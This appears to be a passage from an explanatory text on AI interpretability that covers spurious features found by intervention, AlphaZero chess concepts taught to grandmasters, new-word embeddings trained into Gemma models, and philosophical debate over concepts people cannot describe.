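A successful intervention can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on anything. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. For example, the two values might be (−1, −½) for "The man next to the counter" and (1, −½) for "The woman next to the counter". The model writes "is" when the second value is negative and "are" when it is positive, so it correctly continues both sentences with "is".

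Suppose a researcher treats the diagonal between the two directions as a single feature. Swapping that feature copies the sum of the two values from the "woman" sentence and keeps the difference between them from the "man" sentence. The result is (0, ½), and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. Sutter and colleagues searched real models for directions whose swaps produce the desired output, and found such false features in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

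The third step would expose the false feature in this example, because without any intervention the model continues the "woman" sentence with "is". That step would not help if the two properties occurred together in every sentence tested.

The procedure also compares only the listed classes. Every CoinRun level starts at the left, so "away from the start" fits the agent's behaviour as well as "to the right" does. Starting the agent in the middle of a level, with a sign of where levels normally begin, might distinguish these two. Other classes nobody has thought of could still fit every result.

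## Can a model have a concept for which people have no word?

Chess is a good place to look for classes that nobody has thought of, because people have been naming its ideas for centuries. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In 2021, McGrath and colleagues reported that they could nevertheless read human chess concepts from its activations. AlphaZero had evidently arrived at some of the same classes as human players, but this kind of search mostly finds concepts that people already have.

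### Finding directions in AlphaZero's plans

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They define a concept as a concise unit of knowledge that one agent can pass on to help another with a task.

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search uses these to explore possible continuations and picks the most promising. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with ones it had explored and rejected. They assumed that a concept explains the preference and that a direction *v* in one layer represents it. If *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations *t* moves into the preferred and rejected continuations, *v* has to satisfy

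*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

Among the directions that meet the condition, the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. The condition requires a minimum gap between the two sides, because a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. Suppose a layer has three activations and the minimum gap is 1. The activations for the preferred continuation exceed those for the rejected one by (1, 1, 0) after one move and by (−1, 1, 1) after two. The method then chooses (0, 1, 0), because only the second activation is higher for the preferred continuation both times. For plans meant to prevent something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

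They checked the method on human concepts, where they knew the right answers. On new positions from a set of strategic puzzles, the directions satisfied the condition 92 percent of the time. Pushing the activations along them also made AlphaZero solve more of the puzzles, so the network seems to use these directions. This intervention tested only human concepts, so it is indirect evidence about the new ones.

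### Testing for teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero learned late by using positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They then tested whether each candidate concept could help another network.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20 percent of the positions that best illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it to match the teacher's move probabilities on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Students trained on the concept also improved on random positions, though less, so they had learned something about chess in general as well. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

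The test for novelty used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. The researchers ran both sets through AlphaZero's network. In the layer they used most, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the *k* main directions in each set:

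novelty = (squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games)

For example, suppose the concept's direction is (3, 4), the main direction in the human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The best reconstruction from the human games is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16, and the best from AlphaZero's games is (0, 4), with a squared error of 9. The novelty score is therefore 16 − 9 = 7. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of those that remained.

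All these activations come from AlphaZero, so the score shows which of the model's directions are better represented in its own games than in human games. It doesn't measure what people know, since a grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely reach a position where it applies.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports percentages without naming the players, and these percentages correspond to the following counts:

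| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player's improvement amounts to a single puzzle.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then withdrew the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king's defences, which made a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero planned to gain space by advancing a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

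Schut and colleagues describe this concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, combined with exploiting weaknesses. That description would fit many good chess moves, so the grandmaster probably learned more from the examples. Part of the concept, provoking a pawn weakness with a bishop, is also an old idea, and the researchers thought the queen sacrifice might be the new element.

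The players may have learned AlphaZero's style instead of particular concepts. AlphaZero tends to give less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces. Someone who noticed this while studying a dozen solutions would guess its moves correctly more often in any position. The researchers controlled for general improvement in the student networks by training some on random positions, but describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. The new puzzles may also have been easier. A better test would teach one concept and compare improvement on new puzzles for that concept with improvement on puzzles for another.

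The scores could also understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. The study is good evidence that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples, but weaker evidence that they learned the specific classes its directions pick out.

### Coining new words

The AlphaZero study used examples to avoid needing new vocabulary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose creating that vocabulary. They point out that when researchers call part of a network a "sentiment neuron", people tend to assume that the network's category matches the human one. A new name would remind them that the two may differ. People could also combine the new word with old ones, for instance to ask for an answer that is good by the model's standards but short.

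A word enters a language model as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to a Gemma model and trained only its embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To capture the model's own standard of a good answer, they had it write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained the embedding so that, when a request used the new word, the model was more likely to give the highest-scoring answer and less likely to give the lowest-scoring one.

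When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, the model produced answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for answers that were "extremely not" good, the average was 3.2. Training had not included the negated phrase, so the model could combine the new word with "not". But the difference is small, and the ordinary word "good" might have produced a similar one.

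In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model to explain new words it had learned. They taught Gemma-3-4B seven words, each from 2,100 example answers that shared a property, such as being a single sentence long. None of the examples described the property. The researchers then asked the model for synonyms and asked it a list of open questions, and a second model condensed its replies into an instruction.

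To check these explanations, they replaced the new word in a request with the synonym or the instruction. In the table, 0 percent means the model's usual behaviour and 100 percent means behaviour that matches the training examples.

| Property | New word | Model's long explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
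| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **39%** |

The long explanations worked nearly as well as the words themselves, so the model could often put what it had learned into ordinary English. But an explanation can work without being accurate. The explanation for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, or to reply with random characters. Following it produces answers that a judge would rate as very wrong, but it doesn't describe wrong answers in general, most of which are coherent.

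In an earlier, informal trial, the model produced a stranger synonym, "lack", for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When Hewitt and colleagues prompted it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same request, the median length for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The class here, brevity, is ordinary, and only its link with "lack" is unfamiliar to people.

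Another of their experiments used the class of responses to which a Gemini model assigned a higher average probability than it did to a reference answer to the same question. After training on a new word for this class, Gemma produced such responses 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when it was only given five examples in its prompt. People can define the class precisely, but they would need Gemini's probabilities to tell which responses are in it.

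### Locating a class without understanding it

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider a more radical possibility, that a language model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. Their proposal depends on the difference between locating a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can find it repeatedly, measure when it is active and predict what happens if they change it. They have interpreted it when they can say what it represents. They could locate a representation without being able to interpret it, just as they could identify Gemma's new words by their embeddings without knowing what the words meant.

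Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. People might call this "broken expectations", but the model's class could be more specific. All the examples in the paper are hypothetical.

One proposal is to look for structures that recur across contexts and have consistent effects when researchers intervene on them, but that have no stable description. The lack of a stable description is an unreliable sign on its own, because automated descriptions often vary even for features with ordinary meanings, and a direction that mixes two familiar classes would also be hard to describe.

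Researchers might have missed features for which people have no word, because a probe requires labels and researchers often judge the features of sparse autoencoders by whether people can describe them. The features found so far are therefore a biased sample, and their familiarity is poor evidence that unfamiliar ones don't exist.

### More classes than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that there are more possible classes than descriptions. It rests on a theorem by Georg Cantor, which can be illustrated with a network that has infinitely many possible internal states. Some of these states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, for instance by length and then alphabetically. There is then a class that includes state 1 exactly when the class in description 1 excludes it, includes state 2 exactly when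 the class in description 2 excludes it, and so on. This class differs from every described class in at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out.

Real networks have a finite number of states because computers store numbers with limited precision. Every class of states therefore has a finite description, even if it is just a list of its members, but most of these descriptions are extremely long. For example, three units that can each be on or off have 2³ = 8 states, which form 2⁸ = 256 possible classes. Only 255 strings of binary digits are shorter than eight digits, so at least one class needs a code as long as a full list with one digit for each state, marking whether it belongs to the class. For a large network, such a list would be far too long to write down.

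The argument is limited, since it would apply equally to the states of a pigeon's brain or a weather system. Nearly all the classes counted are arbitrary collections that play no part in what the system does. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that whether trained models use distinctions beyond human concepts is an empirical question.

The network's weights, the feature's direction and a threshold also give a shorter description of any class that a feature picks out, because together they determine exactly which inputs activate it. This description may run to billions of numbers and be no help to a reader. But it is complete, so for a real feature the difficulty is finding a description people can understand.

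### Davidson on what nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argued against the idea that other thinkers might have concepts completely different from ours. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he associated a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. A completely different scheme would then belong to a language we could not translate at all. But anything that convinced us that we could not interpret some activity as language would also be a reason to doubt that it was language.

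Davidson recognised that this reasoning by itself comes close to assuming that a language must be translatable. He therefore added that we can't work out what speakers mean without also working out what they believe. If we could interpret none of their words, we would have little reason to credit them with complex thoughts. He also rejected the idea of partly untranslatable schemes. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they agree with us about a great deal, and any remaining disagreement could be a difference in belief or in concepts.

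The same reasoning can be used to question whether xeno-representations are concepts. Suppose researchers find a direction that has consistent effects but nobody can interpret it. They would know that it is part of the model's mechanism, but so is much else that nobody would call a concept. The error criterion would be especially hard to apply, because researchers can't say that a feature has responded to the wrong thing without some idea of what it should respond to.

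One reply is that Davidson shows at most that we could not recognise a completely alien concept, not that none exists. Another is that understanding doesn't always require translation. Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, objects that Davidson's principle conflicts with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. A child learning to talk, for instance, has no earlier language to translate into. Hernández Iglesias also thinks the principle doesn't fit with the rest of Davidson's philosophy, but does not conclude that people live in different conceptual worlds.

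### What the chess players could learn

If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, they learned them from examples, much as a child learns a word. Their success would count against a strict version of Davidson's principle, that a concept must be expressible in the words people already have. But it fits his view that differences make sense only against a background of agreement. The grandmasters shared the rules, the pieces and the aim of winning with AlphaZero, and they could explain many of its moves in ordinary chess terms.

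The result also gives little support for concepts beyond human understanding. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn, so their study was not designed to find unteachable ones. They discarded 97.6 percent of candidates at that stage, but these aren't evidence of unteachable concepts either, since many may have been familiar ideas or directions that fitted only one position.

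It therefore matters what people mean when they say there is no word for a model's class:

| Situation | What people can do | Best available example |
|---|---|---|
| No word yet | describe the class briefly or learn it from examples, then name it | AlphaZero's plans, if the grandmasters learned the concepts and not just its style |
| No short description | identify members with a long definition or an instrument, and perhaps learn to recognise them | responses that Gemini finds more probable than a reference answer |
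| No possible description | at most locate the feature and measure its effects | none |

A new word solves the problem only in the first case. In the second, people would still need the definition, the instrument or a lot of practice to apply the word. If any finite description counts, the third case is impossible for a feature of a real network, because the network's weights are such a description. But the feature might still have no description that a person could understand.

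Researchers could look for evidence of this by giving people and a second network the same examples of a class, with feedback, and testing both on new examples. If only the network learned to sort the new examples, the class might be beyond human understanding. The people might also need more examples, as the pigeons did to learn "same" and "different".
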